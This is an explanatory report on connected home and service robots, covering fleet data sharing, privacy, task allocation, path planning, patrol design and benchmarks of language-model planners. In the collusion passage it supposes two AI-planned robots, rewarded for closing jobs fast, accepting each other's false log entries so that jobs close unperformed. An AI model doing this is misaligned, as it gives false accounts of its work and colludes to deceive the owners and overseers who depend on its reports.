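# Networks of home and service robots: coordination, collusion and security

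## What connected home and service robots are and what they share

A connected home or service robot is a machine that moves around a home, hospital, hotel or street, does at least part of its work without a person steering it, and exchanges data with other machines or its manufacturer. Two or more robots that exchange information, directly or through a shared server, form a connected fleet, even if they have different owners. For example, two neighbours' robot vacuums belong to one fleet if the manufacturer trains its software on data from both flats and sends the updated software to both, a practice called fleet learning.

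How useful and safe such a fleet is depends on what the machines send each other and on what each one does with a report it cannot check. Suppose somebody spills water on the kitchen tiles in a flat with a robot vacuum, a robot mop and a humanoid. The humanoid's camera records a shiny patch, which its software classifies as water. All three machines need the information "wet floor in the kitchen", but for different reasons. The vacuum has to keep water out of its motor, the mop should go there, and the humanoid could slip.

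### Robots in use in late 2026

Household robots outnumber professional service robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, mostly for domestic chores, and almost 250,000 professional service robots. The market-research company IDC counted 32.72 million household cleaning robots shipped that year, including lawn mowers as well as vacuums, according to a release from the manufacturer Roborock (2026).

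The International Federation of Robotics bases these totals on a sample of 238 suppliers. It does not extrapolate from them to the whole industry, and it strongly discourages comparing one year's report with the next. For example, an earlier release put consumer sales in 2024 at close to 20 million. Compared with that number, the 2025 figure would be a rise of about 71%, but the federation reports growth of 37%.

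Five brands (Roborock, Dreame, Ecovacs, Xiaomi and Mova) accounted for 75% of the 7.885 million robot vacuums shipped in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC figures reported by a Korean news site (박, 2026, *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%*). This concentration matters for safety as well as for prices, because if a brand runs one set of servers for all its customers, a fault there can affect a very large number of homes at once.

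Transport and logistics robots are the best-selling professional robots, with 117,500 sold in 2025. This group includes both delivery robots and machines that move goods inside warehouses, and the federation's release gives no separate figure for deliveries on pavements or in hospital corridors. The robot carts that carry linen and medicines around hospitals are separate from "medical robots", a class whose growth comes mainly from surgical machines. Patrol robots are rare by comparison. The federation's earlier release counted 3,100 search, rescue and security robots combined sold in 2024.

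Suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) in 2025, for commercial and professional work. The federation adds that most current uses are specialised and often require a person to operate the robot remotely. Few humanoids have reached households. The household model closest to sale is NEO, a 168 cm, 30 kg robot from the American company 1X. 1X takes pre-orders at $20,000, or $499 a month for a subscription that ships later, and plans deliveries mainly in the United States in 2026 and elsewhere from 2027. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that 1X's Californian factory started production at the end of April 2026 and that employees received the first robots to try at home. On 3 November 2026, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming".

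Most of what outsiders know about these machines' abilities comes from the companies that build them. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* relates that Figure, a Californian competitor, tested a humanoid in 30 homes it had never been in. Figure reported that the robot completed 56% of its trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. No independent reviewer has confirmed the result, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that the system is a research milestone, not a product on sale. The vacuum and mop in the invented flat are ordinary purchases, but the humanoid is a little ahead of what is available now.

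### How far each kind of sharing has got

Robots that work in pairs within one home have been on sale for years. In 2019 iRobot introduced a Roomba vacuum that could start a Braava mop when it finished vacuuming. The signal between them carries very little information, which is part of its appeal.

Matter, a smart-home standard maintained by an industry body called the Connectivity Standards Alliance, lets devices from different brands work with the same app or speaker. It has covered robot vacuums since 2023. It carries commands and status reports (start, stop, docked, stuck), which contain much less information than a shared floor plan. Humanoids may eventually send such commands to other devices. Koetsier describes a video from 1X in which a detached NEO head, a factory reject, picks a film on request and starts it on the television. He reports that employees already use such heads to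 connect their homes. This is a demonstration by 1X's own staff, not a feature that customers can rely on.

Most vacuums that have an app come with a vendor cloud, the manufacturer's servers that store robots' data, pass on commands and send out software updates. 1X has announced a more demanding version for its robot NEO, which, according to the order page, *NEO*, will have "basic autonomy" at delivery and scheduled sessions in which an employee remotely supervises it through tasks it has not learned. In one early press trial, SMARTmania reports, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot's every movement, and it still took over a minute to bring a bottle of water from the fridge.

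Workplaces have software and standards for managing fleets of robots from different brands. Open-RMF, a free software framework with roots in Singapore's hospitals, lets these robots share lifts and corridors, and the German car industry's VDA 5050 specification defines the messages between transport vehicles and a central controller. Homes have little that compares, and an owner with three brands of robot usually has a separate app for each.

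The newest kind is a group of robots run by one model, which companies have so far only demonstrated. In May 2026, Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* showed two humanoids tidying a bedroom in under two minutes, including making the bed together. Both ran the same vision-language-action model, a trained network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. According to Figure, the robots had no shared planner or central coordinator and exchanged no messages. Each inferred from its own cameras what the other was about to do with the comforter. Figure does not report how many attempts failed, so the video shows that this can work but not how often. Coordinating by watching each other also makes a fleet harder to audit, because the robots leave no messages to log or check.

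### What the robots exchange, and who can read it

The table shows the usual case for robots that work through a vendor cloud, where encryption protects data on its way to the server but the server can read it. Products differ, so a buyer should ask the maker about each row.

| Item | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Walls, furniture, room names, forbidden areas | The owner; the vendor, if its servers store the map; any robot that receives a copy |
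| Position | Where the robot is and where it has been | The owner, the vendor, and the fleet manager at a workplace |
| Camera images | Rooms, people, papers on a table | The robot's software; a remote operator during a session; staff or contractors, if the vendor collects images |
| Task status | "Kitchen mopped", battery level, faults | The owner, the vendor and any linked smart-home system |
| Commands | Start, stop, go to a room | The sender, the receiving robot and every server in between |
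| Peer messages | Reports that one robot sends another without a central planner | The robots addressed; any server that relays them; people in radio range, if the link lacks encryption |
| Training data | Images, movements, corrections by remote operators | The vendor and the contractors who label the data |
| Software | Updates and learned models | The vendor; the owner can usually install it but not inspect it |

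Write access to a robot's commands and software matters more than read access, because anyone who can issue commands controls a machine inside the home. Reading the command "mop the kitchen" reveals only a small fact about the household.

Camera images are the most sensitive data these robots share, and on NEO their use involves several separate permissions. During a remote session, the operator looks through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. The owner has to schedule the session and then admit the operator, and lights on the head change colour while the operator is connected. 1X also promises to blur people and to let owners mark rooms the robot may not enter, but SMARTmania points out that blurring a face does not hide the letters on the table. In published answers quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says that it does not sell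 the data or build a profile from it and that owners "can always opt out" of helping to improve the robot. Even if an owner opts out, SMARTmania reports, a robot working on its own occasionally sends sensor data to the company's servers to finish a task, although the company says it does not keep the data there. Refusing training therefore restricts what the company may do with the images, but some of them still leave the house.

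Promises of this kind can fail to protect people once a company passes their data to contractors. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 photographed the homes of testers who had agreed to the collection, and gig workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures. Some of the workers shared photographs in closed social-media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot and the labelling company both called this a breach of contract.

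### The layers of one robot

A connected home or service robot has five layers relevant to this report. Sensors (cameras, bump switches, distance meters) measure the surroundings. Motor control turns the wheels or joints and keeps a humanoid upright. The planner is software, possibly a language model, that selects the robot's next action. A radio connects the robot to nearby devices, and a cloud link connects it to the manufacturer.

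Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write the path from instruction to movement as a chain, here without its time indices:

(*u*, *m*, *o*) → *s* → *h* → *p* → *a* → *r* → *x*

The user's task is *u*, stored history and memory are *m*, and raw sensor readings are *o*. The software uses these to build a description of the world (*s*), reason about it (*h*), form a plan (*p*) and convert the plan into an executable action (*a*). The action changes the robot's state (*r*) and then its physical surroundings (*x*), which the sensors measure again in the next round. For the humanoid in the invented flat, *o* is the image of the shining patch, *s* contains the entry "kitchen floor: wet", *h* is the inference that wet tiles are slippery, *p* is a route through the hall, and *a* is a series of footsteps.

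The vacuum receives the same entry by radio, without having sensed the water itself. For the vacuum, the entry is a claim, meaning a statement the robot receives from elsewhere and has not checked. The claim can still be stored in the same place in *s* as the vacuum's own measurements. Unless the software also stores the claim's provenance (its original source, any intermediaries and the evidence that came with it), no later step can distinguish it from a measurement.

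In some robots, nobody can look up the entry. Liu and colleagues note that a vision-language-action model trained from end to end may not expose *s*, *h* and *p* as separate steps. Builders can still keep some separation. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes the three tiers of Figure's Helix 02. A small network of 10 million parameters handles balance and coordination, replacing what the company says were over 100,000 lines of hand-written code.

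The layers also work at very different speeds, which largely determines where each can run. Figure says its two bed-making robots update their predictions tens of times a second. A planning model that 1X presented in January 2026 generates a short video of the task and then converts it into movements. It needed twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of motion. A planner that slow can run on a distant server, since a short network delay adds little. Balance control has to run on the robot itself. A sensibly built humanoid that loses its internet connection may therefore be unable to plan its next action, but it should not fall over.

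### Three ways to organise a team

With one central planner, every report goes to a single program and every assignment comes from it. In the invented flat, this program might run on a small computer in the hall or in a vendor cloud. The humanoid sends it "wet floor in the kitchen" with the time and the picture. The planner marks the kitchen as wet on a shared map, orders the vacuum to stay out, sends the mop in and routes the humanoid through the hall. When the mop reports that it has finished, the planner allows some time for drying and reopens the room. The robots share one version of the facts, and reports can be checked in one place before any robot acts on them. However, an error in the planner affects all three robots, and whoever runs the planner can read everything.

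When robots work as peers, none of them is in charge. The extreme case is the robot swarm, in which the group's behaviour arises only from local interactions between machines, possibly hundreds or thousands of them. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026) write in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* that such a group scales easily and can potentially keep working when some of its members fail. Three household machines are hardly a swarm, but they can coordinate in the same way. The humanoid sends a peer message to the vacuum and another to the mop. Each updates its own map, and the mop sets off because its own rules send it to wet floors.

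Messages between robots may not arrive, however. Strobel and colleagues warn that purely local communication can split a group for long periods into parts with inconsistent information. If the vacuum is under a bed and out of radio range when the humanoid sends its warning, the vacuum keeps its old map and later drives into the water. Designers face another difficulty because they want a result from the group but can only program its individual members. The article calls this the micro–macro link problem.

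Strobel and colleagues propose two roles for language models in groups of robots. As a designer, the model writes the control code or the plan for the group. As an operator, it receives sensor readings and incoming messages as text and responds by selecting one of the robot's functions, such as driving to a given point. Earlier messages can stay in that text to preserve context. People could read what the robots write to each other, which Strobel and colleagues see as a gain for accountability. But a message from another robot would also become part of the text the model uses to choose its next action, and a false message could stay there for some time. The article is a viewpoint that argues for a design and contains no measurements from homes.

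Figure's bed-making robots are also peers, but they don't send each other messages. If the robots in the hypothetical flat worked the same way, nothing would warn the vacuum about water unless it had its own water sensor.

A mixed design gives the planner the slow decisions and leaves the urgent ones to the robots. Strobel and colleagues expect something similar for swarms, with language models handling high-level orchestration and either language models or conventional controllers handling immediate reactions. In the flat, the humanoid sends its warning straight to the vacuum, which stops at the kitchen door. The humanoid also sends the warning to the planner, which dispatches the mop and maintains the map. This works only with a rule for disagreements, because the planner may still be ordering the vacuum into the kitchen based on an older map. A reasonable rule would be that any warning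 can stop a robot, but only the planner can declare the floor dry. False warnings would then delay some cleaning, which is less serious than a wet motor.

### Four kinds of failure

Suppose the owner of the invented flat comes home to find the kitchen still dirty. This could have four different causes, and fixing one would not fix the others.

The robots may have coordinated poorly. The mop's rule is to start only after the vacuum has finished a room, and the vacuum's rule is to stay out of a room until the floor is dry, so each waits for the other all afternoon. Every report is true, every machine works as its maker intended, and no outsider is involved. A better rule for who goes first solves the problem.

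Another possibility is that an error spread from one robot to the others. In this case, the humanoid's software mistook sunlight on the tiles for a puddle, so the vacuum stayed away and the mop wetted a dry floor. The humanoid's next picture then did show water, which seemed to confirm its first report. This is a cascade, a chain in which one robot's error changes the behaviour of others that are working correctly. Better clocks or a better schedule would not have helped, but a second, independent check of the floor before the mop set off probably would have.

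Intrusion means that someone gets in without permission, through a stolen password, an insecure radio link or the manufacturer's servers. A flaw in the systems behind DJI's robot vacuum gave an outsider this kind of access to strangers' machines. In the flat, an intruder could send "wet floor in the kitchen" every hour to keep the vacuum away, or could look through the humanoid's cameras and send nothing. In the second case the robots would behave normally, so the owner could not detect the intrusion by watching them.

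Collusion is coordination among some agents that serves their own aim against the instructions or interests of the people they work for, and it is often concealed. Suppose that language models plan for the vacuum and the mop, and that training has rewarded both for closing jobs quickly. The vacuum's planner records the kitchen as too wet to enter, the mop's planner records it as already mopped, and each accepts the other's false entry, so both jobs close although neither machine has left its dock. Helping each other without messages, as Figure's robots did with the comforter, is not in itself collusion. That depends on whose purpose the coordination serves, which we can't tell from the two log entries alone, since two faulty sensors could have produced the same pair. Telling these explanations apart requires a formal test, and most of the evidence that AI agents collude comes from software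 without a body.

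## Dividing work among several robots

A fleet can waste an afternoon even if every robot works and every report is true, as happened when the vacuum and the mop each waited for the other. A person or program has to decide which robot takes which room, which one goes through a doorway first and, for patrol robots, when to revisit each stretch of corridor. Mathematicians solved much of this long before robots entered homes. The evidence on teams whose plans are made by a language model is recent and comes almost entirely from simulation.

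### Assigning rooms to robots

Task allocation means deciding which robot does which job. In its simplest form, the assignment problem, each robot takes exactly one job and the goal is to minimize a total, such as time. The invented example below shows how many minutes each robot needs for each room, including the drive there.

| Robot | Kitchen | Hall | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 7 |
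| B | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The obvious method, assigning the fastest pair of robot and room first, can miss the lowest total time. Here it gives A the kitchen (2 minutes) and then C the hall (7), which leaves B with the bedroom (9), for a total of 18 minutes. The best assignment sends A to the hall (3), B to the kitchen (3) and C to the bedroom (8), for a total of 14. A should leave the kitchen to B because A is quick in two rooms and B in only one.

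In symbols, let *c*ᵢⱼ be the cost of robot *i* doing job *j*, and let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the robot gets that job and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every robot and Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every job.

Three robots can be assigned to three rooms in only six ways, and a program can try them all. For ten robots and ten rooms, there are 3,628,800 possible assignments. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one without trying them all, in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the team's size. This is fast enough for a household or a hospital ward, where the difficult part is obtaining the numbers in the table.

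The best plan also depends on what the owner wants to minimise. The 14-minute plan has the lowest total working time, but C is still cleaning the bedroom after 8 minutes. If A takes the bedroom, B the kitchen and C the hall, the total rises to 17 minutes, but the whole flat is clean after 7. Engineers call this finishing time the makespan.

A language model can help to fill in the table. *FLEET* (2025) describes a system in which a model reads the instruction and produces a graph of which jobs must come before others, and a score for how well each robot suits each job. A conventional scheduler then uses both to minimise the makespan. This seems a sensible split, because the model is good at working out, for example, that a mop can't pick up socks, and the scheduler gets the arithmetic right. Planners that rely on the language model alone do worse, and *FLEET* lists their problems as coordination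 errors, jobs in the wrong order and poor recovery when part of a plan fails. According to *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, models may also assign jobs to robots that physically can't do them unless the prompt describes what each robot can do.

### Auctions and wrong estimates

A central planner needs all nine numbers before it can start. In an auction, each robot estimates its own times and sends them as bids, which is useful if the robots have information that the planner lacks, such as a nearly full dustbin. In the simplest version, an auctioneer (one of the robots, or a small program) announces one room at a time. Each robot without a room bids the number of minutes it expects to take, and the lowest bidder gets the room.

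Auctioning the three rooms takes 3 announcements, 6 bids and 3 awards, or 12 messages if a broadcast counts as one. A central planner needs 6, because each robot sends it one list of costs and receives one assignment. The auction requires almost no computation, but its result depends on the order in which the rooms are auctioned. If the kitchen comes first, A wins it and the total is again 18 minutes. Starting with the bedroom gives 17 minutes, and only starting with the hall gives 14.

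An auction with rising prices, which Dimitri Bertsekas proposed in 1979, avoids this problem. Every room starts with a surcharge of zero, and a robot can take a room from another by raising the surcharge. A will accept a surcharge of at most one minute for the kitchen, because the hall would take it only one minute longer. B will accept up to five, because its next-best room takes 8 minutes instead of 3. B therefore gets the kitchen, A switches to the hall and C takes the bedroom, for a total of 14 minutes. The surcharges affect only the bidding and aren't part of this total. If every raise also includes a small fixed amount, here less than a third of a minute, ties can't stall the auction and it ends at the best assignment, although it needs more rounds of messages.

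None of these methods can correct a bad estimate. If B's map doesn't show six chairs left in the kitchen, the room might take B 10 minutes instead of 3. The 14-minute plan then takes 21 minutes. The best plan with the true figure would take 18, so the seven-minute error delays the team by only three minutes. If B instead bids too high, say 9 minutes for a kitchen it could clean in 3, the team settles on an 18-minute plan. B never enters the kitchen under that plan, so the logs don't show the error.

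When several robots are equally unsure how long a job will take, an auction is also likely to pick one that guessed too low. A fleet manager can compare each robot's bids with its actual times, correct its later bids, and re-auction jobs that overrun. It also helps to give each robot an unfamiliar room occasionally, because this is the only way to discover that its estimate was too high. The manager can't tell from these records whether a robot misstated its estimates on purpose or had a bad map.

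### Sharing floor space and doorways

A robot that has been assigned a room still needs a clear route to it. One common method divides the floor into cells about the size of a robot and time into short steps. A shared table has an entry for every cell at every step. Before it moves, a robot reserves each cell on its route for the steps when it will be there, and no other robot may reserve that cell for the same steps.

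Suppose the vacuum leaves the kitchen while the mop comes in from the hall. The vacuum reserves the doorway for step 3, the hall cell just outside it for step 4, and a cell off to the side for step 5. The mop's planned route uses the same hall cell at step 3 and the doorway at step 4. The two robots are never in the same cell at the same step, so a simple reservation table would accept both routes, but they would collide while swapping places. The table therefore has to forbid swaps as well. The mop then waits to one side and takes the hall cell at step 5 and the doorway at step 6, two steps later than planned.

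Reservations need few messages, since a robot can send its whole route at once, but they depend on robots keeping to schedule. If the vacuum stops because a sock has jammed its brush, its later reservations are wrong and the mop has to plan again. In a larger fleet, this replanning can spread from robot to robot through the reservation table.

Robots that reserve only their next cell can block each other permanently, as when a vacuum in the doorway needs the hall cell that a mop occupies, while the mop needs the doorway. This deadlock requires four conditions at once: a cell holds only one robot, each robot keeps its cell while it waits for the next, nothing can force a robot to leave, and the robots are waiting for each other in a closed circle.

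Removing any one of the conditions prevents the deadlock. A robot can reserve the doorway and the free space beyond it together or not at all, so that it never waits in the doorway. A fixed ranking also works, with the lower-ranked robot reversing out of the way. Alternatively, both robots can back off and try again after random waiting times. With a fixed wait, such as three seconds, two identical robots will meet in the doorway again every time.

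Language models can also plan routes, but their reliability depends on the form in which they receive the map. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) reports tests in the driving simulator CARLA. The model consistently produced valid routes when it received a list of which points connect to which. Given coordinates instead, it occasionally found a shorter route but was more likely to send a vehicle off the map. In a home, a planner that works with a list of rooms and doors is probably safer than one that generates its own coordinates.

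### Regular and unpredictable patrols

A patrol is never finished, so its quality depends on idleness, the time a place goes without a visit. According to *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus, 2014), Chevaleyre proved in 2004 that robots visit places considerably more often when they all travel round one loop, equally spaced, than when each patrols its own section.

In an example from Agmon and colleagues, four robots patrol a closed fence 100 metres long at one metre per second. If they space themselves evenly, a robot passes every point every 25 seconds, which is the best possible result when measured by idleness, the time a point goes unvisited. But an intruder who has studied the patrol and needs 20 seconds to get through can start as soon as a robot passes and be inside five seconds before the next one arrives, so the patrol never catches them.

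Agmon and colleagues therefore make the robots turn round at random. At each time step, all robots go straight on with probability *p* or all turn round with probability 1 − *p*, and a turn takes one step. They assume the worst about the intruder, who knows *p*, can see where the robots are and chooses the weakest point. The best patrol is the one that makes detection at this point as likely as possible:

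*p*\* = arg maxₚ minᵢ *D*ᵢ(*p*)

Here *D*ᵢ(*p*) is the probability that a robot visits segment *i* of the fence during the *t* steps the intruder needs. It is calculated with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

The robots still have to stay equally spaced. The chance of detection falls as the distance to the nearest robots grows, so uneven spacing would leave a wider gap that an informed intruder would use. The robots therefore all turn at the same moment, which requires a reliable radio link or identical lists of pseudo-random numbers. Anyone who steals the list can predict the patrol again.

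Random turning helps only against intruders of intermediate speed. Let *d* be the number of steps between neighbouring robots, which is 25 on this fence. Even a regular patrol catches an intruder who needs *d* steps or more to get through. One who needs less than about half of *d* can always find a segment that no robot can reach in time. The 20-second intruder falls between these limits. For robots 16 steps apart, Agmon and colleagues found that the best value of *p* was always above 0.8, so the optimal patrol mostly goes straight.

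Suppose the robots patrolling the fence turn at random, with probability 0.1 each second (an invented figure). They spend a tenth of their time turning, so the average gap between visits rises from 25 seconds to about 28, and the gap no longer has a guaranteed maximum. But every point on the fence now has at least a 28% chance of a visit before the intruder gets through, whereas some points had no chance with regular rounds.

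Better sensors can remove the dilemma. According to Agmon and colleagues' formula for long-range sensing, robots that can see five metres ahead would catch the 20-second intruder on every regular round, provided their sensors never miss anything. Their proofs cover identical robots patrolling a loop. They also cite simulations of more general layouts by Sak and colleagues, in which no patrol method was best everywhere. For a hotel, the choice depends on what the robot is looking for. Regular rounds are better for finding water leaks and blocked fire exits, and random turns are worthwhile only against people, who can watch the robot.

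### Early experiments with language-model planners

The methods described so far need someone to define the jobs and costs in advance. A language model can instead start from an instruction such as "get the flat ready for guests". In 2023, researchers began to test whether one model should plan for the whole team or each robot should have its own.

*RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023) gave each robot arm its own GPT-4 agent, with information only about what that arm could see and do. The agents discussed the task in English until one of them proposed a plan. Software checked whether the arms could reach their targets without colliding, and returned the reasons if they couldn't. For comparison, a single GPT-4 planner received what all the arms could see. Over six simulated tabletop tasks with 20 runs each, the single planner succeeded in 81% of runs and the separate agents in 75%. The single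 planner did much better at packing groceries (82% against 44%) but worse at sorting cubes (70% against 93%), where it made mistakes while trying to satisfy every arm's limits at once.

RoCo's teams had two or three robots. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) tested teams of up to 32 in four simplified warehouse tasks on a flat grid. It compared a central planner, a group of peers and two mixtures of these. In one mixture, a central model proposed a plan and the peers discussed it. In the other, the central model made the plan, each robot's model checked its own part, and the central model revised the plan after any objection. The table gives the share of 40 trials that succeeded.

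| Task | Peers | Peers with a central first plan | Central planner | Central planner with objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes between cells | 25% | 52.5% | 75% | 82.5% |
| The same, with possible collisions | 0% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| Mobile robots in a warehouse | 0% | 5% | 15% | 62.5% |
| Lifting boxes together | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 100% |

Objections helped most where robots could collide, because a robot's own model could detect that its assigned move would end in a crash. In the lifting task, the planner that accepted objections did ten percentage points better than the plain central planner but used about 22 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The peers used about 50 times as many and did worst. They often repeated one another's latest messages or proposed the same action over and over.

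The models of the time caused some of this failure. GPT-4 could process only 8,192 tokens at once, and Chen and colleagues counted a trial as failed if the discussion exceeded that limit. Too much text was harmful even below the limit. When the central planner with objections received the full record of earlier discussions instead of only past positions and actions, its success rate in the warehouse fell from 62.5% to 52.5%.

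### Results from 2025 and 2026

*RoboTeam* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran a much harder test, with 4 to 16 simulated arms, camera images instead of exact positions, and a clock that kept running while the models computed. The 36 tasks included passing long timbers from arm to arm and building pictures from hundreds of cubes. The model gpt-6.1-sol worked under four kinds of organisation: one agent for all arms, one worker per arm under a controller, the same workers without a controller, and an adaptive system in which a controller created temporary helpers when there was work to share.

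All four completed between 27 and 29 tasks. Fan and colleagues ran each combination only once, and repeated runs of the adaptive system differed by one or two tasks, so these scores are effectively equal. The large gaps between organisations in 2023 had disappeared, at least for this model, but the systems still differed in speed. Within six hours, the three systems with several agents had each completed 22 or 23 tasks, while the single agent had completed 14. With the largest teams, the typical task took 22 hours for the single agent and 5.5 hours for the workers under a controller.

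The faster systems used more messages and tokens. A typical task took 471 messages with a controller, 421 among peers and 184 in the adaptive system. The systems with permanent workers used 1.9 and 1.7 times as many tokens as the adaptive one. Even the adaptive system needed 3.5 hours and 218 million input tokens for a typical task, and about a third of the individual steps failed at least once before they succeeded. A simulated arm can pick up a dropped cube and try again, but a glass dropped by a household robot may break.

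In one run that Fan and colleagues examined closely, at least one agent was computing 90% of the time, while at least one arm was moving only 43% of the time, so a faster motor would do little to speed up the work. Strobel and colleagues suggest that robots do their high-level planning before a mission or in quiet periods, which would suit a household where most work is the same every day.

The choice of model made the largest difference. With the adaptive system, opus-5.5 completed 27 tasks and gpt-6.1-sol 28, but none of the four other models completed more than three. When gpt-6.1-sol received exact object positions instead of images, it completed all 36. Its main weakness was locating objects in images, which reorganising the team would not fix.

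A smaller model can match a larger one if its developers train it for the job. In *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots described their abilities, bid for leadership and elected a leader, which proposed a division of labour. In the hardest packing task with two types of robot, the team succeeded in 28% of runs with GPT-4o and 56% with a four-billion-parameter model trained on about 30,000 examples of such work. With the smaller model, the robots also exchanged about a third as many messages. A model of that size is more realistic for a robot that has to keep working without an internet connection.

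### How many robots are worth having

Several robots can finish a job sooner than one if they can work in parallel. *RoboOS-NeXT* (2025) reports that three simulated wheeled robots with a shared memory needed 58% fewer steps than one robot, and five needed 76% fewer. A perfect division of the work would have saved 67% and 80%, so coordination added few steps. The success rate fell by 6% with three robots and 9% with five.

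*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a less favourable pattern in a household simulator. Adding a second agent helped most models, but as teams grew towards five agents, success levelled off and then declined. Each team shared 60 steps, so agents in a team of five had only 12 each. The benchmark therefore measures how well a team uses its total effort, and extra robots would help more if the owner mainly cared about how soon the work was finished. In pairs, most models did best with one agent as leader. In larger teams the leader became a bottleneck, and teams whose agents sent messages to everyone caught up.

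In the same study, success was about 12 percentage points higher when agents made concrete requests, such as asking another to fetch a particular object, than when they did not. With general assignments of rooms or subtasks, success was about 2 points higher if every agent could go everywhere, but 11.5 points lower if they had to hand objects to each other. These are correlations, and agents may well send more messages when a task is already going badly. Still, they suggest that a message such as "take the cup from the hall table" is more useful than "you do the hall".

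Weaker models may need a coordinator that stronger ones can do without. *COOP²* (2026) tested language-model agents in a survival game, which resembles a home less than a household simulator does. Central communication raised the score of six agents running GPT-5.4-mini by about 60%. It cut the score of three agents running the stronger GPT-5.4 by about 67%, because their independent plans were already good and synchronising them only added overhead. But increasing the number of uncoordinated GPT-5.4 agents from three to six lowered the score by about 15%, as they competed for the same resources.

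Evidence about large fleets is limited. Most systems in the survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* got worse as the number of robots grew, and few of their developers had tested them with more than about ten. A hospital that wants to run 40 carts should probably rely on a conventional scheduler and use a language model only to interpret requests.

### When separate zones are enough

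Coordination takes the least effort when it is done once. In the invented flat, the owner could permanently assign the hall to A, the kitchen to B and the bedroom to C. As long as the nine numbers stayed roughly the same, the robots would finish in 14 minutes of total work every day without exchanging messages. Fixed zones suit jobs that each robot can complete alone, in rooms it can reach without crossing another's path. They also protect privacy, since no robot has to tell another where it is or what it has seen.

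Giving each robot its own zone fails when the robots depend on each other. Liu and colleagues found that removing communication always lowered success, but much more in tasks where agents had access to different rooms and had to pass objects between them. *CommCP* (2026) compared robots that shared what they had found with robots that explored by fixed rules without communicating, and found that the advantage of sharing grew with the size of the scene. Faster messages helped early in the search, but once the robots had explored enough, success rates were almost the same at every message speed, so a household fleet can usually tolerate a slow link.

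The worst weakness of silent zones is that no robot takes over when another breaks down. If B gets stuck under the sofa, the kitchen stays dirty because A and C return to their docks once their own rooms are finished. A short status message, "kitchen not done", is enough for A to take over, and robots that report being stuck can already send one.

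## Combining reports from several robots

A message such as "kitchen not done" helps only if it is true, and the robot that receives it often can't see the kitchen. One safeguard is to ask several robots and believe the majority. Its protection depends on whether the robots make the same mistakes and on how many false reports the combining method can tolerate. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical proofs and simulations. The few experiments with real robots took place in research settings, not in people's homes.

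### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose three robots each judge whether a floor is wet, and each is wrong 10% of the time (an invented figure). If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two robots err at once:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Suppose three robots report whether each floor tile is wet, and each robot is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and with five robots this falls to 0.9%. But if all three robots run the same vision model, and this model mistakes sunlight for water, they will all be wrong about the same tiles. The majority is then wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single robot.

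In most fleets, robots probably share some errors but not all. If three robots are each wrong 10% of the time, including 5% of cases in which a shared fault misleads all three, and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding robots with the same fault cannot bring this below 5%. For an owner who wants a second check for wet floors, a moisture sensor on the mop is therefore more useful than another camera with the same software.

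Some ways of making robots consistent also make their errors more alike. In their viewpoint on language models in swarms, Strobel and colleagues suggest giving all robots identical prompts when they need to behave the same way. This should make the robots agree more often, but it won't necessarily make them more accurate. They also propose running several models on each robot as a backup, which helps against shared errors only if the models make different mistakes.

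### Merging maps without counting a report twice

Before two robots can combine their maps, they have to align them. A robot vacuum usually measures positions from its own dock, so "three metres east" refers to different places on two vacuums' maps. The software looks for features that appear on both maps, such as corners and doorways, and calculates the rotation and shift that make them coincide. A wrong match is worse than a wrong measurement because, if a hotel's patrol robots confuse two identical corridors, the combined map shows every obstacle from one corridor in the other.

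After alignment, the software combines the maps cell by cell. In a common type of map, the occupancy grid, each cell records the probability that something is standing on that patch of floor. Suppose the vacuum and the mop both started from even odds, and each now puts the probability of a chair in one cell at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If their observations are independent, the software can multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

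This calculation is wrong if the mop never detected the chair and only copied the cell from the vacuum's map, in which case the correct probability is still 80%. If the vacuum receives its own report back from the mop and multiplies again, its estimate rises although neither robot has rechecked the floor. After one more exchange the odds are 64 to 1, or about 98%, based on a single uncertain reading. Such loops form easily because each robot may pass on its merged map, even when none is programmed to deceive the others.

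The best remedy is to record where each observation came from and count it only once, however many robots pass it on. If a fleet has lost these records, it can merge reports more cautiously by averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of adding them. Two reports with odds of 4 to 1 then combine to give 4 to 1. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a related method for position estimates, covariance intersection, in 1997. The drawback of averaging is that two independent sightings of the chair also leave the probability at 80%.

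Two robots' maps can also disagree when neither is wrong. The vacuum passes under a table that blocks the humanoid, and a chair may have moved between two visits. A merged map that records heights and times can keep both observations, whereas a simple vote would delete one.

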